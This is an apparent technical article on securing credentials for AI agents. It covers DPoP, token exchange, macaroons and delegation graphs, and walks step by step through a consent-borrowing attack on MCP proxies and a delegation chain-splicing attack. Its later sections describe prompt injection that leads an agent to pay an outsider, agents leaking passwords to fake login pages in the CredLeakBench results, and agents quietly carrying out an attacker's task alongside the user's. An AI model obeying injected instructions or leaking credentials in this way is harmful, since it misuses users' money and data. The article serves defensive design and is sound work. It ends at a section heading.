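An agent's pace varies with its model and task. For this calculation, assume that one agent makes a tool call every 10 seconds and that a simple script, which doesn't wait for a model, sends a request every 0.2 seconds. Assume also that the service sets no limit and the token is new.

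| Sender | One-hour token | Five-minute token |
|---|---:|---:|
| One agent, one call every 10 seconds | 360 | 30 |
| Twenty copies of that agent | 7,200 | 600 |
| One script, five requests a second | 18,000 | 1,500 |

Cutting the lifetime from an hour to five minutes divides each figure by twelve. But even the slowest sender in the table could make 30 payments of £950 in five minutes, or £28,500. A thief who wants to copy the studio's customer list might need only one request. Short lifetimes protect much better against someone who finds a token late than against software that reads a token and uses it at once.

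With DPoP, the authorization server can tie only the refresh token to the client's key and keep issuing ordinary access tokens. The services need no changes, and a thief who has copied both tokens loses access when the current access token expires.

Each signed DPoP proof contains a hash of a particular access token, so proofs made in advance stop working when that token expires. Fett and colleagues therefore advise against long-lived DPoP tokens at services that don't use nonces.

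### Adoption in late 2026

DPoP can work in practice, but support for it is patchy among the services that agents use. According to WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026), the social network Bluesky requires it, and FAPI 2.0, a security profile for financial and other high-risk services, accepts it.

The token theft rules in the July 2026 Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification call for measures such as secure storage and short-lived access tokens, but don't mention proof of possession. Most of the live MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues counted didn't use OAuth, so DPoP, which works with OAuth tokens, could not have protected those connections. The WIMSE proof token is still a draft, and its details are still changing. In July, Kasselman and colleagues described it as having its own header, but the August version uses the standard "Authorization" header.

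The method works only if the client, the authorization server and the service all support it. Fett and colleagues expect a service that doesn't recognise DPoP to ignore the thumbprint and accept the token as a bearer token. This lets a company upgrade its services one at a time, but a stolen token still works at those it hasn't upgraded.

Coordination is harder with MCP because a client can't assume that all authorization servers support the same kind of proof. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* explains that OAuth developed around many applications using one authorization server, whereas an MCP client may connect to many servers, each with a different authorization server that the client discovers at runtime.

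Key-bound credentials also take more work to operate. The client needs somewhere safe to keep its key and should create a new proof each time it retries a failed request. The service may have to issue nonces, allow for inaccurate clocks and recognise its own address after a proxy has rewritten it. MCP servers on the user's own machine may not use HTTP, in which case there is no method or web address for a DPoP proof to cover. An individual draft, *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (Ambekar, 2026), proposes key-bound credentials for MCP and other protocols beyond HTTP, with a way to replace keys without interrupting active sessions.

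In Sweeney's design, a credential broker checks signatures for services that can't. A thief who copies the agent's DPoP-bound token can't use it at the broker without the agent's private key, but a bearer token stolen from the broker would still work at the service.

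## Passing authority from user to agent and from agent to agent

A signature that matches a token's key shows which program is presenting the token, but not that the user gave the program any authority (claim 3). The evidence for claim 3 gets weaker when one agent passes work to another.

Suppose the studio's owner asks her agent to prepare the quarterly tax return. The agent gives part of the job to a bookkeeping firm's accounts agent, which needs to read the quarter's receipts in the studio's document store. The owner approved "Studio Agent" on a consent page months ago, but she has never heard of the accounts agent. The store has to decide whether her approval covers the accounts agent's request.

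### Four ways to pass on access

Developers use the word "delegation" for at least four things that the studio's agent could do here:

- It could hand over the secret, which means giving the accounts agent the studio's API key.
- It could forward its own OAuth token unchanged.
- It could exchange its token, which means asking the authorization server for a new one that the accounts agent can use.
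- It could attenuate its token, if the format allows, by adding restrictions and passing on the narrower version.

The accounts agent then sends the same request in each case. If the store logs everything that the credential reveals, the entries differ:

| What the studio's agent did | What the store's log shows | Who is missing from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Handed over the API key | The studio's key read the receipts | The owner and both agents |
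| Forwarded its token | The studio's agent read the receipts for the owner | The accounts agent |
| Exchanged its token | The accounts agent read the receipts for the owner, after the studio's agent | Nobody, if the new token names them all |
| Attenuated its token | Someone used the owner's grant, limited to one folder until Friday | The accounts agent, unless a restriction names it |

Handing over the key and forwarding the token both let the recipient impersonate the credential's original holder, because the store sees only that holder. Forwarding leaves the more misleading log. If the receipts later appear on a public website, investigators can trace a request made with the key only to the studio, whereas the log entry for a request made with the forwarded token names the studio's agent, which didn't make the request.

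Token exchange can produce delegation, in which the record shows both the user and the agent acting for her. According to South, services today often log an agent's call exactly as they would log the user's own, which leaves "a black hole for accountability and forensics". The proposed solution is a token with separate identifiers for the user and the agent.

Even that record can disappear at the last step, because many older services accept only an API key. For these services, South suggests a gateway that reads the detailed token and swaps it for the key. The gateway's log then has both names, but the service's log has only the key, so an investigator has to match the two logs.

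### Why an MCP server may not forward a token

The easiest way for an MCP server to reach the service behind it is to send on the agent's token. Model Context Protocol (2026) forbids this "token passthrough", and Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives the reasons:

- The service's log may show requests under an identity other than that of the MCP server that sent them. The MCP server may also be unable to read a token from another issuer, so it can't tell its own clients apart.
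- Rate limits, request checks and monitoring may depend on a token's audience. A client whose token works in both places can go directly to the service and avoid the MCP server's controls.
- The service may assume that the MCP server has already checked the token. If the MCP server hasn't, a thief with a stolen token can use it as a relay for taking data out.
- If several services accept the same token, an intruder at one of them can use it at the others.

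Audience checks are the safeguard here, because a token meant for the MCP server should be useless at the service behind it.

Kasselman and colleagues also describe token forwarding as an antipattern and say that tools should exchange the token for a new one. If the service has its own login, the MCP server can instead send the user to a web page to approve the server's access. South describes this option, called URL mode. It keeps the user's password and the resulting token away from the agent's program.

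Some developers think the ban is too burdensome. The blog post *MCP's identity crisis* (peteski22, 2025) cites a proposal, supported by sixteen developers, that would have let clients pass tokens directly. It also quotes a project collaborator who called an MCP server with OAuth "a bit too heavy" for enterprises. Sixteen supporters are too few to show what developers in general think, but the complaint is believable because so many servers still use static keys. A company that runs the agent, the MCP server and the service might lose little by forwarding tokens, because it can combine its own logs. But the protocol also has to work between parties that don't know each other, where an MCP server could keep the token and use it for something else.

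### An attacker who borrows the user's consent

A token can have the right audience and still lack a real grant behind it. Model Context Protocol's security guide describes an attack on MCP proxy servers, which connect many clients to another company's service under one fixed client identifier. If the studio's agent reached the document store through such a proxy, the attack would go as follows:

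1. The owner connects her agent through the proxy. The store's authorization server asks for her consent and leaves a cookie in her browser, which records that she approved the proxy's identifier.
2. An attacker registers his own client with the proxy and gives a reply address on his own website.
3. He sends the owner a link that starts an authorization for his client.
4. She clicks it. The authorization server recognises the cookie, skips the consent page and sends the proxy an authorization code.
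5. The proxy writes an authorization code of its own and sends it to the attacker's reply address.
6. The attacker redeems that code for a token and reads the owner's files through the proxy.

The store receives a valid token from a client the owner approved. But that client was the proxy, and the authorization server could not see which client was behind it. The guide requires the proxy to ask for consent separately for each client before it contacts the authorization server. The proxy's consent page must show the client's name, the requested scopes and the reply address. Without this page, the store can wrongly treat a client as approved by the user. The attack works only when several conditions hold at once, including automatic registration and a consent cookie, so careful proxies can avoid it.

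### Token exchange with one agent and then two

The IETF published OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange in 2020 as RFC 8693. It lets a client send an authorization server a token and ask for a different one. Suppose the studio's agent has already obtained this token for the document store:

```json
{"iss": "https://auth.documents.example",
 "sub": "studio-owner",
 "aud": "https://api.documents.example",
 "scope": "files:read",
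 "exp": 1791385200,
 "act": {"sub": "studio-agent"}}
```

The "sub" field names the user, as before. The "act" field, short for actor, names the party that is acting for her.

The studio's agent now wants a token for the accounts agent. It sends the authorization server two tokens. The subject token represents the owner's access, and the actor token, which the accounts agent has supplied, identifies the party that will use that access:

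```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.documents.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&subject_token=TOKEN_SHOWN_ABOVE
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&actor_token=TOKEN_IDENTIFYING_ACCOUNTS_AGENT
&actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
&scope=files:read
```

If the authorization server agrees, it issues a token with a second layer:

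```json
{"iss": "https://auth.documents.example",
 "sub": "studio-owner",
 "aud": "https://api.documents.example",
 "scope": "files:read",
 "exp": 1791385200,
 "act": {"sub": "accounts-agent",
         "act": {"sub": "studio-agent"}}}
```

The outer "act" names the accounts agent, which is acting now, and the inner one names the studio's agent, which passed on the work. A third agent would add another layer outside these two.

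RFC 8693 also allows an exchange without an actor token. The new token may then name only the owner, in which case the accounts agent is impersonating her. Knowing that a company uses token exchange therefore isn't enough to tell whether its logs identify its agents. A service also can't always count the agents by counting the layers in the chain, because in at least one implementation an agent that exchanges the same token twice for its own use appears twice.

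Developers also disagree about where to put the agent's name. Kasselman and colleagues use "client_id", while South mentions the "act" and "azp" fields. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) complains that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types. The specifications also lack a standard way to mark whether an actor is, for example, a person or an agent.

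### What "informational only" means

The store may record the whole chain of actors, but the standard requires it to consider only the top-level fields and the current actor when making an access decision. *Chain splicing writeup*, an analysis from a mailing list, quotes the rest of the rule: "Prior actors identified by any nested act claims are informational only".

Suppose the store has heard that someone took over the studio's agent on Monday. On Tuesday it receives the two-layer token. The current actor is the accounts agent, which has a clean record, and the standard doesn't let the store refuse the token because the studio's agent is listed as an earlier actor. The store has to rely on the authorization server to refuse such an exchange before issuing the token.

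The nested names don't limit the accounts agent's permissions either. Only the top-level scope does, and, as Sweeney objects, existing standards don't prevent authority from widening as it passes from one agent to the next. An authorization server may well prevent this, but the store can't verify that from the token.

The rule is practical because the authorization server works out who may do what, and the store can read the result without evaluating a history of unfamiliar agents. This is reasonable when one organisation runs both. When several organisations add links to the chain, the store relies on an authorization server's record of steps that the server may not have observed, and the standard doesn't require the agents to sign their own steps.

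In February 2026, the analysis of "delegation chain splicing" reached the mailing list of the IETF's OAuth group. Sweeney summarises the attack, which needs a compromised agent that takes part in two unrelated jobs. In the studio's case it might work like this:

1. For the tax return, the compromised agent holds a token for the owner's receipts.
2. For a delivery, it has received a token that identifies a courier firm's agent.
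3. It sends the authorization server the receipts token as the subject token and the courier's token as the actor token.
4. The server finds that both are genuine and issues a token under which the courier's agent reads the receipts for the owner.

The authorization server's signature is valid, but the chain records a delegation that never happened. If the new token is a bearer token, the compromised agent can use it, and the store's log will attribute the agent's actions to the courier. An authorization server can stop this by checking that the owner's token allows that particular actor. RFC 8693 defines an optional field, "may_act", for this check.

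Sweeney proposes a signed receipt for every step that lists the identifiers of the old and new tokens and of both agents, along with the permissions passed between them, so nobody can combine tokens from different jobs unnoticed. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define six ways to preserve a chain. Three of them merely declare the chain, disclosing all of it, part of it or only the current actor. Partial disclosure is useful because a full chain would reveal to the document store which bookkeeping firm the studio employs, and perhaps which contractors that firm uses.

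### Macaroons: narrowing a token without the issuer

Token exchange requires a call to the authorization server for every new agent. South describes an alternative for networks in which agents find one another as they work. Token formats such as macaroons and Biscuits let an agent restrict a token without calling the server, then pass on the restricted token.

A macaroon depends on a function called HMAC. It takes a secret key and a message and produces a short code. Anyone with the key can produce the code for any message, but someone who has only the code can't work backwards to the key. The service that issues a macaroon starts with its own secret key *K* and an identifier for the grant. Each added restriction, which the format calls a caveat, then produces a new code, with the previous code as the key:

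```text
s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)
sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, restrictionᵢ)      for i = 1, 2, 3, ...
```

Only the latest code travels with the macaroon. Suppose the document store gives the studio's agent a macaroon for all of the owner's files. It consists of the identifier "grant-4471" and the code *s₀*. The agent adds two restrictions before it calls the accounts agent:

```text
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "folder = receipts/2026-q3")
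s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "time < 2026-10-09T17:00Z")

passed to the accounts agent:
    grant-4471
    folder = receipts/2026-q3
    time < 2026-10-09T17:00Z
    s₂
```

When the accounts agent asks for a receipt, the store looks up *K* and repeats the three calculations from the identifier and the restrictions it has received. If its result equals *s₂*, nobody has altered the list. The store then checks that the receipt is in the right folder and that the deadline hasn't passed. It must refuse the request if it doesn't understand a restriction, because otherwise the restriction would have no effect.

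The accounts agent could add a third restriction, such as a single file name, because it has *s₂* and can use it as the next key. But it can't remove the deadline, because it would have to present *s₁*, which it never received and can't calculate from *s₂*. Changing the deadline to next year also requires *s₁*, since that was the key for the second restriction. To drop the folder restriction and keep the deadline, it would need *s₀*.

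The studio's agent still has *s₀*, which lets it read everything. If it sends the accounts agent the original macaroon by mistake, or if an attacker gets both versions, the restrictions don't help.

The narrowed macaroon is still a bearer credential. A thief who copies those four lines from a log can read the receipts until Friday, because the store doesn't check who presents the macaroon. The studio's agent could add a restriction requiring the presenter to sign with the accounts agent's private key, if the store can enforce it. Without that restriction, the macaroon can still limit what its holder does, but it shows only that someone holds part of the owner's grant, not who narrowed it or who is using it.

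Another limitation is that whoever verifies a macaroon needs *K*, and anyone with *K* can issue new ones. This suits a service that checks its own tokens. Biscuits use public-key signatures instead, so a service can verify a Biscuit without being able to issue one.

### Separate tokens for the user, the agent and the grant

In an ordinary OAuth token, the authorization server states that the user approved the agent. An earlier proposal would let the user state it herself. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, start from OpenID Connect, the widely used login system built on OAuth, and describe three tokens:

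- The user's ID token, which the login provider signs, contains information about the person. It is the same token that she uses when she logs in to websites today.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities, limitations and connections with other systems.
- The delegation token authorises this agent to act for this person. She signs it herself, and it contains references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes.

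The owner would log in to her provider, register the accounts agent there and sign the delegation token. With made-up field names, the token might contain:

```json
{"user_token_hash": "9f2c...",
 "agent_token_hash": "41ab...",
 "permissions": ["read receipts/2026-q3"],
 "goal": "Prepare the quarterly tax return",
 "expires": "2026-10-09T17:00Z",
 "revocation_check": "https://login.example/revoked"}
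```

The store checks her signature, the expiry and the permissions, and confirms that the two hashes match the tokens it received. The bookkeeping firm can't attach the grant to a different agent, because the hash would no longer match. This is much better evidence for claim 3 than a "client_id" field, since the user has signed a statement about a particular agent. She needs a signing key that the store can connect to her. Most people would need software to manage that key, and an attacker who controlled the software could sign grants in their names.

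The agent-ID token can also prevent misunderstandings between honest parties. In an example from South and colleagues, a physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials, and the portal treats the agent as having all the physician's abilities. The agent can read only text, so it ignores a specialist's video assessment and produces a diagnosis from the rest of the file. With information about this limitation, the portal could have prompted a person to watch the video.

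South and colleagues don't trust a model to enforce permissions written in plain English, because terms like "sensitive data" have no fixed meaning. They propose that a model translate the user's sentence into formal rules, which the user then reviews. They recommend rules about resources, such as folders, over rules about tasks, because conventional software can list folders and enforce the limits. In their example, a user wants to keep an agent out of financial folders, and the model writes a rule denying access to "financials2023". If another financial folder were called "budget", the user would have to notice that the rule omitted it. They leave the reliability of the translation to later work.

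As described, the delegation token covers only the step from the user to an agent. If the studio's agent chose the accounts agent by itself, the owner would not have signed anything naming the accounts agent.

### Exchange between organisations

South's OpenID Foundation paper concludes that OAuth works well for one agent using several tools inside a single trust domain, a set of systems for which one authority identifies users and software. For example, a company's assistant can read its customer database and its internal documents because both rely on the same login provider. Difficulties arise when an agent crosses into another organisation's systems, works for days without the user or brings in other agents.

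The paper's example is a financial adviser's agent that collects data from a bank, an investment platform and a credit agency. The platform can't look up users in the bank's systems, so it needs some reason to believe that the customer authorised the agent. OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains handles this with two exchanges, which Kasselman and colleagues set out. If the bookkeeping firm had its own authorization server, the studio's agent would get access there as follows:

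1. The agent gives its current token to the studio's authorization server, which returns a signed statement for the firm's authorization server. The standards call the statement a JWT authorization grant.
2. The agent presents the statement to the firm's authorization server, which checks the signature and issues an access token for the firm's service.

The second token can retain the identities of the user and the original client. But the firm must already trust the studio's authorization server, and it learns of the owner's consent only from that server. A related method, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, starts from the user's login at a provider that all the authorization servers trust. It suits a company whose employees use many outside services, because they don't have to log in again at each one.

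Chaining shows the next organisation where the request came from, but as Sweeney points out, it doesn't limit what each party in the chain may do. The firm's server has to choose suitable permissions for someone it knows only through the studio. Workload identity doesn't solve this problem, because systems like SPIFFE depend, as South notes, on control of the infrastructure where the software runs, and the firm can't inspect the studio's machines.

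### Delegation as a graph

A token fixes a grant at the moment of issue. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, researchers at Huawei, keep the grants in a central graph instead and consult it at every request. The graph's nodes are people, agents and resources. Its edges record facts such as "the owner may read this folder" and "the owner has delegated to the studio's agent". An agent may read a folder if it belongs to two sets at once:

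```text
agents that may read the folder =
    agents with an active session in the folder's scope
  ∩ agents that a permitted reader has delegated to,
    directly or through other agents
```

A scope here is an area of work, such as "tax", rather than an OAuth permission. In the studio's graph, the owner may read the receipts, she has delegated to her agent until Friday, and her agent has delegated to the accounts agent. The accounts agent also has a session open under "tax", so its request to read the receipts succeeds. On Saturday the owner's delegation has expired, so the accounts agent's next request fails, even though the delegation from her agent hasn't changed. With an exchanged token, the accounts agent might have kept access until the token expired.

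The edges can have conditions. Besides time limits, Ibrahim and Li describe delegation that works only in a given context, stops after a set number of steps, or needs approval from several people. They prove that the graph admits an agent only if a person has the permission, an unbroken chain runs from that person to the agent, and there is a session in the right scope.

The proof doesn't identify which person the agent is working for. Suppose the owner and a trainee both delegate to the same agent, and only the owner may read the payroll folder. The trainee asks for salary figures while the agent has a session open whose scope covers that folder. The schema as printed records the session's agent but not the person whose task it is, so the owner's delegation satisfies the check and the trainee gets an answer from files she isn't allowed to open. A separate agent identity for each person would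 avoid this. South gives a similar example, in which a finance director's agent answers questions in a group chat and discloses salaries to colleagues. No popular protocol yet supports an agent that several people share.

Ibrahim and Li measured how much the extra facts slow down access decisions. They built artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, loaded it into OpenFGA, an open-source authorization engine, and ran 1,000 operations for each size of dataset. The largest datasets gave these results:

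| Measure | Modelled on Google Drive | Modelled on Slack |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stored facts, including delegations | 786,300 | 386,700 |
| Median time per check with agents | 6.8 ms | 4.5 ms |
| Median time compared with no agents | 1.30 times | 1.22 times |
| Mean time compared with no agents | 2.20 times | 2.16 times |
| Median time to record a new delegation | 9.4 ms | 5.2 ms |

A few milliseconds are negligible compared with the time a model takes to choose an action. The mean rose far more than the median, which indicates that a minority of checks became much slower. Some of the difference may have come from the test itself, because one in five operations in the version with agents added new delegations, while the comparison only read existing data.

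The test also provides little evidence about long chains, because the generated chains extended at most two steps beyond the first agent. No real agents took part. The design assumes one central trust domain that every agent can reach, so the bookkeeping firm would have to send its agent's requests through the studio's system or persuade the studio to use the firm's.

### Whether OAuth can handle chains

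Ibrahim and Li argue that OAuth is ill-suited to chains of agents because a token's contents can't change after issue, scopes describe actions chosen in advance, and a chain would require several nested tokens. Sweeney lists seven gaps in existing standards, including the lack of enforced narrowing, identities for short-lived agents, audit trails that organisations can share, and a quick way to cancel a whole chain.

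Kasselman and colleagues argue that developers mostly need to combine existing standards. The user approves the first agent through OAuth, tools exchange tokens instead of forwarding them, and identity chaining connects organisations. Inside a single service, transaction tokens replace the access token with one specific to that transaction. They concede that their draft doesn't cover how an agent turns a task in ordinary language into a list of permissions, and that asking the user for approval halfway through a task may need further design work.

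The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Sweeney's protocol combines existing standards, adding no new token format or type of grant, and he presents it as a companion to the draft by Kasselman and colleagues. The two-layer token above also shows that OAuth can record a chain of delegation. A token need not fix the owner's decision at the time of issue, because a service that checks each token with the authorization server can learn that she has withdrawn her approval.

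The objection about consent is harder to answer. The owner saw one page, which named one agent. The token that the authorization server issues for the accounts agent shows that the server permitted the second step, but not that the owner did. She could approve every new agent herself, but South expects users with many agents to start approving requests without reading them. A limit set in advance, such as "only agents from my bookkeeper, and only these receipts", seems more workable. The authorization server would need to enforce it at each exchange, which RFC 8693 permits but doesn't require.

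Cancelling a chain of tokens is also difficult. South calls revocation "largely unsolved" where agents narrow tokens without contacting the issuer. With macaroons, a service can cancel a token and everything derived from it by refusing the original identifier, but only if every place that accepts them is told to refuse it. Sweeney's draft involves a central server in every step and requires that it cancel a token within one second and everything derived from it within five. These times are requirements, not measured results, and every new agent must be able to reach the server. The draft also recommends no more than five steps in a chain. South suggests limiting how many operations a token allows, not only how long it lasts, because an agent can do a great deal in the minutes before a token expires.

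Few of these methods are finished standards. In June 2026, the OAuth group expanded its charter to include agents that act for users, and by July, according to Sweeney, several dozen individual drafts covered some part of the problem. One draft, *OAuth 2.0 Extension: On-Behalf-Of User Authorization for AI Agents*, would have named the acting agent in the original consent request, but it had expired in February.

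| Method | What it adds to the evidence for claim 3 | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth Token Exchange | Names the user and the current agent | Published standard since 2020 |
| Identity chaining across domains | Carries the user's identity to another organisation | IETF draft approved for publication |
| Best practices by Kasselman and colleagues | Combines existing standards | Individual draft in July, later adopted by an IETF working group |
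| Actor chains by Prasad and colleagues | Preserves earlier agents' names | Individual draft |
| Actor profile by McGuinness | Represents agents consistently across tokens | Individual draft |
| Signed receipts by Sweeney | Ties each step to the one before | Individual draft |
| Macaroons | Limits a grant, without naming its holder | In use, for example for upload tokens at the Python Package Index |
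| Three tokens by South and colleagues | Adds the user's own signature | Research proposal |
| Delegation graph by Ibrahim and Li | Checks the whole chain at each request | Research prototype |

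## Authorised agents that follow an outsider's instructions

A complete record of delegation shows that the studio's owner authorised her agent, but not who chose a particular request. If the agent reads a web page about invoice CP-310 and follows its instructions to pay Calder £950, claims 1 to 3 are true, but claim 4 is false because the page's author chose the payee and the amount.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 report on the model's testing, defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in tool results that an agent processes during a task. The attack succeeds if the model follows the instruction as though the user had given it. The attacker only has to leave text where an agent will read it, whereas the thief who took METR's key had to find an unlocked application and prompt the agent himself.

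An injected instruction can lead an agent to misuse a credential in two ways. The agent may use it on the outsider's behalf, as in the payment to Calder, and replacing the key doesn't prevent this. Or the agent may send the credential to the outsider, who can then make requests without the agent until somebody revokes the credential.

### How far the comparison with Hardy's compiler goes

The agent is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. In each case, an outsider supplies a name (BILL or Calder Paper), and a program acts on it using authority that somebody else gave it. The operating system and the payment service both apply their rules correctly.

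But the compiler was carrying out the right task and only used the wrong authority, so the staff could solve the problem by letting it select which authority to use.

The agent also mistakes the payment for part of the owner's task. If its program required the model to specify whose authority to use, the model would probably specify the owner's, and the payment would go through because she is allowed to pay Calder. The author of the web page has no permissions at the payment service that the program could use instead. A program that tracks where the payee's name came from could still refuse the payment, and some designs restrict an agent's actions in this way.

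The compiler was also predictable. Anyone who gave it the name BILL got the same result, so one test would have confirmed the repair. But a model may ignore an instruction nine times and follow it the tenth, so developers can only report how often attacks succeed.

### When one client benefits from another's consent

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) security guide uses the term "confused deputy" for the consent attack on MCP proxy servers, in which an attacker's client benefits from the approval the owner gave another client. The attack exploits the client identifier that all the proxy's clients share and the cookie that records the owner's earlier consent, and it doesn't require a model to misread anything.

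To prevent it, the proxy must get her consent to each client separately. The guide requires the proxy to keep a list of the clients each user has approved, and to reject any reply address that does not exactly match the registered one.

The proxy also generates a random value, called the state, to match the authorization server's reply to the user's request. It must set the cookie that holds this value only after the user has approved the client. Otherwise an attacker could send the user a link that bypasses the consent page, and the proxy would accept the reply.

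In the proxy attack, claim 3 is false because the owner never approved the attacker's client. A developer who implements per-client consent correctly prevents that attack for every user. Per-client consent wouldn't stop the payment to Calder, because the owner did approve her agent and would approve it again. The developer could stop the agent from reading outside text, but the owner uses it partly to read invoices and compare prices.

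Ordinary code can also follow an outsider's instructions. An MCP client fetches login information from addresses that the MCP server supplies. According to the guide, a malicious server can supply an address inside the client's own network, including the one where a cloud machine gets its credentials. The response may then reach the attacker through error messages or later requests. The guide recommends that clients running on servers block private addresses and check redirects, which a program can do without a model's judgement.

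### CredLeakBench: agents and false login pages

An outsider can mislead an agent without giving it any instruction. In phishing, a message leads to a login page that looks genuine but sends the password to an attacker. Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues measured how often agents fall for this in *CredLeakBench* (2026). They ran the tests in a sandbox with 15 invented services, including banks and health providers, and gave the agents made-up passwords and personal records. They counted a leak when any of this information reached an unauthorised destination, regardless of what the agent reported.

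The benchmark has three settings:

- **Directed:** The user gives the agent a web address and asks it to log in to a named service. Half of the 512 cases are deceptive and half are genuine.
- **Autonomous:** The agent has the details of all the accounts and sorts an inbox, but nobody asks it to log in. The 256 cases are again half deceptive and half genuine.
- **Recovery:** A deceptive message concerns a real task, such as a bill that is due. The agent succeeds if it finds the genuine address in its records or an earlier email and logs in there without leaking anything. The main result covers 672 cases.

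The table gives percentages. "Unfinished" is the share of genuine cases in which the agent submitted no form.

| Model | Directed: leaked | Directed: unfinished | Autonomous: leaked | Autonomous: unfinished | Recovered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9 | 13.7 | 1.8 | 63.8 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2 | 6.6 | 1.8 | 88.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6 | 0.1 | 9.4 | 54.7 | 13.1 |
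| GPT-5-mini | 45.8 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 43.8 | 27.7 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9 | 9.4 | 20.3 | 59.4 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5 | 2.7 | 40.1 | 44.3 | 13.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.7 | 12.8 | 41.4 | 45.3 | 8.2 |

Every model leaked in both of the first two settings, even when nobody had asked it to log in. Once an agent had submitted a password, it also tended to enter identity and financial details on a follow-up page.

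Ahmed and colleagues used eight signs of deception, such as misspelt domain names and look-alike characters. One of them, an unencrypted connection to a page with the service's correct domain name, raises the leak rates considerably. Sonnet 5 leaked in 87.5% of the directed cases with this sign, compared with an average of about 10% for the other seven. Sending a password over an unencrypted connection is a mistake, because others on the network may be able to read it, but it differs from sending it to an impostor's site.

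Cautious wording reduced leaks but also left more genuine logins unfinished. Compared with a neutral request, asking GPT-5-mini to check the address before logging in cut its directed leak rate from 59.9% to 9.4%, but raised the share of genuine logins it left unfinished from zero to 46.9%. In the autonomous setting, none of the five closed models completed more than 4.2% of genuine logins when the wording was cautious.

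These figures probably overstate how badly the cautious agents behaved. In half of the directed cases, the researchers withheld the service's official address, so an agent told to log in only if the page was genuine had little to check it against and could reasonably stop. In the autonomous setting, an agent that sorted the inbox but left the login to its user also counted as not finishing. Opus 4.8 never recovered, but it flagged the message in 722 of the 768 recovery cases that the researchers ran, including 96 that they left out of the main result, and most owners would prefer that to a leaked password.

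Better information helped the models more than general caution did. Without guidance, GPT-5-mini leaked credentials in 71.9% of directed cases and left 25.0% of genuine logins unfinished. When the researchers gave the model official addresses and told it to check addresses against them, those figures fell to 22.4% and 1.6%. Five of the seven models improved on both measures.

The agents in these tests could read the passwords. A credential broker that sent each password only to the web address recorded for it, over a properly encrypted connection, would probably have blocked the false logins even when the model mistook a false page for the real one. It would not have stopped an agent from typing other personal details into a false page. The benchmark tests whether agents can be deceived about a destination, so its rates don't show how often the same models would follow an injected command.

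### Injection success rates published in 2026

Published success rates for prompt injection depend heavily on who attacks and how many attempts they get. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

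Anthropic's July card uses a successor to that competition, built with the security firm Gray Swan and others. It consists of 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and the chance of a success within 15 attempts was 2.0%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards. It tested its competitors' models through their public services, which may have included safeguards.

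Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker covers newer models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares 11 open-weight models, including the company's own, Beam. Each test placed the same message, written to look as if it came from the user, in a tool's output. On one of the two sets of tasks, the attack never succeeded against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but succeeded 3.1% of the time against Beam and 43.4% against Inkling 1T.

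Reflection AI acknowledges that a fixed message is a weak test. Gray Swan also attacked Beam with an automated system that makes up to 200 attempts per scenario. Few attempts succeeded, but in most scenarios a persistent search could still find a working attack. The fixed message also almost never worked on Moonshot's Kimi K3, while Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% in Gray Swan's tracker for the later Kimi K3.1 Pro. The models and tests both differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

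| Test | Attack | Selected results |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition, March | People devise attacks in 41 scenarios | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts |
| Benchmark in Anthropic's card, July | Up to 15 attempts with attacks that worked on several models | Opus 5: 2.0%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Up to 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon: 2.3%; Nemotron 3.5 Super VL: 94.3% |
| Beam report, November | One fixed message, with no defence in the prompt | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 0.0%; Inkling 1T: 43.4% |

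The results for 15 attempts also show that failures cluster. If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success would be:

```text
1 − (1 − success rate per attempt)^attempts
```

For GPT-5.6 Sol, this gives about 38%, nearly twice the measured 20.0%. Attacks evidently fail repeatedly in some scenarios and succeed repeatedly in others. If 10,000 agents read a hostile page and each had a 0.2% chance of obeying it, an average of 20 would make the payment. But if they all ran the same model, a particular page might mislead almost none of them or a great many.

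The owner may not notice a successful attack, because the agent may also complete the task the owner asked for. On Reflection AI's other set of tasks, Inkling 1T completed the user's task in 75.0% of attacked runs and the attacker's in 45.4%, so it must have done both in at least a fifth of them.

### Whether better models will solve the problem

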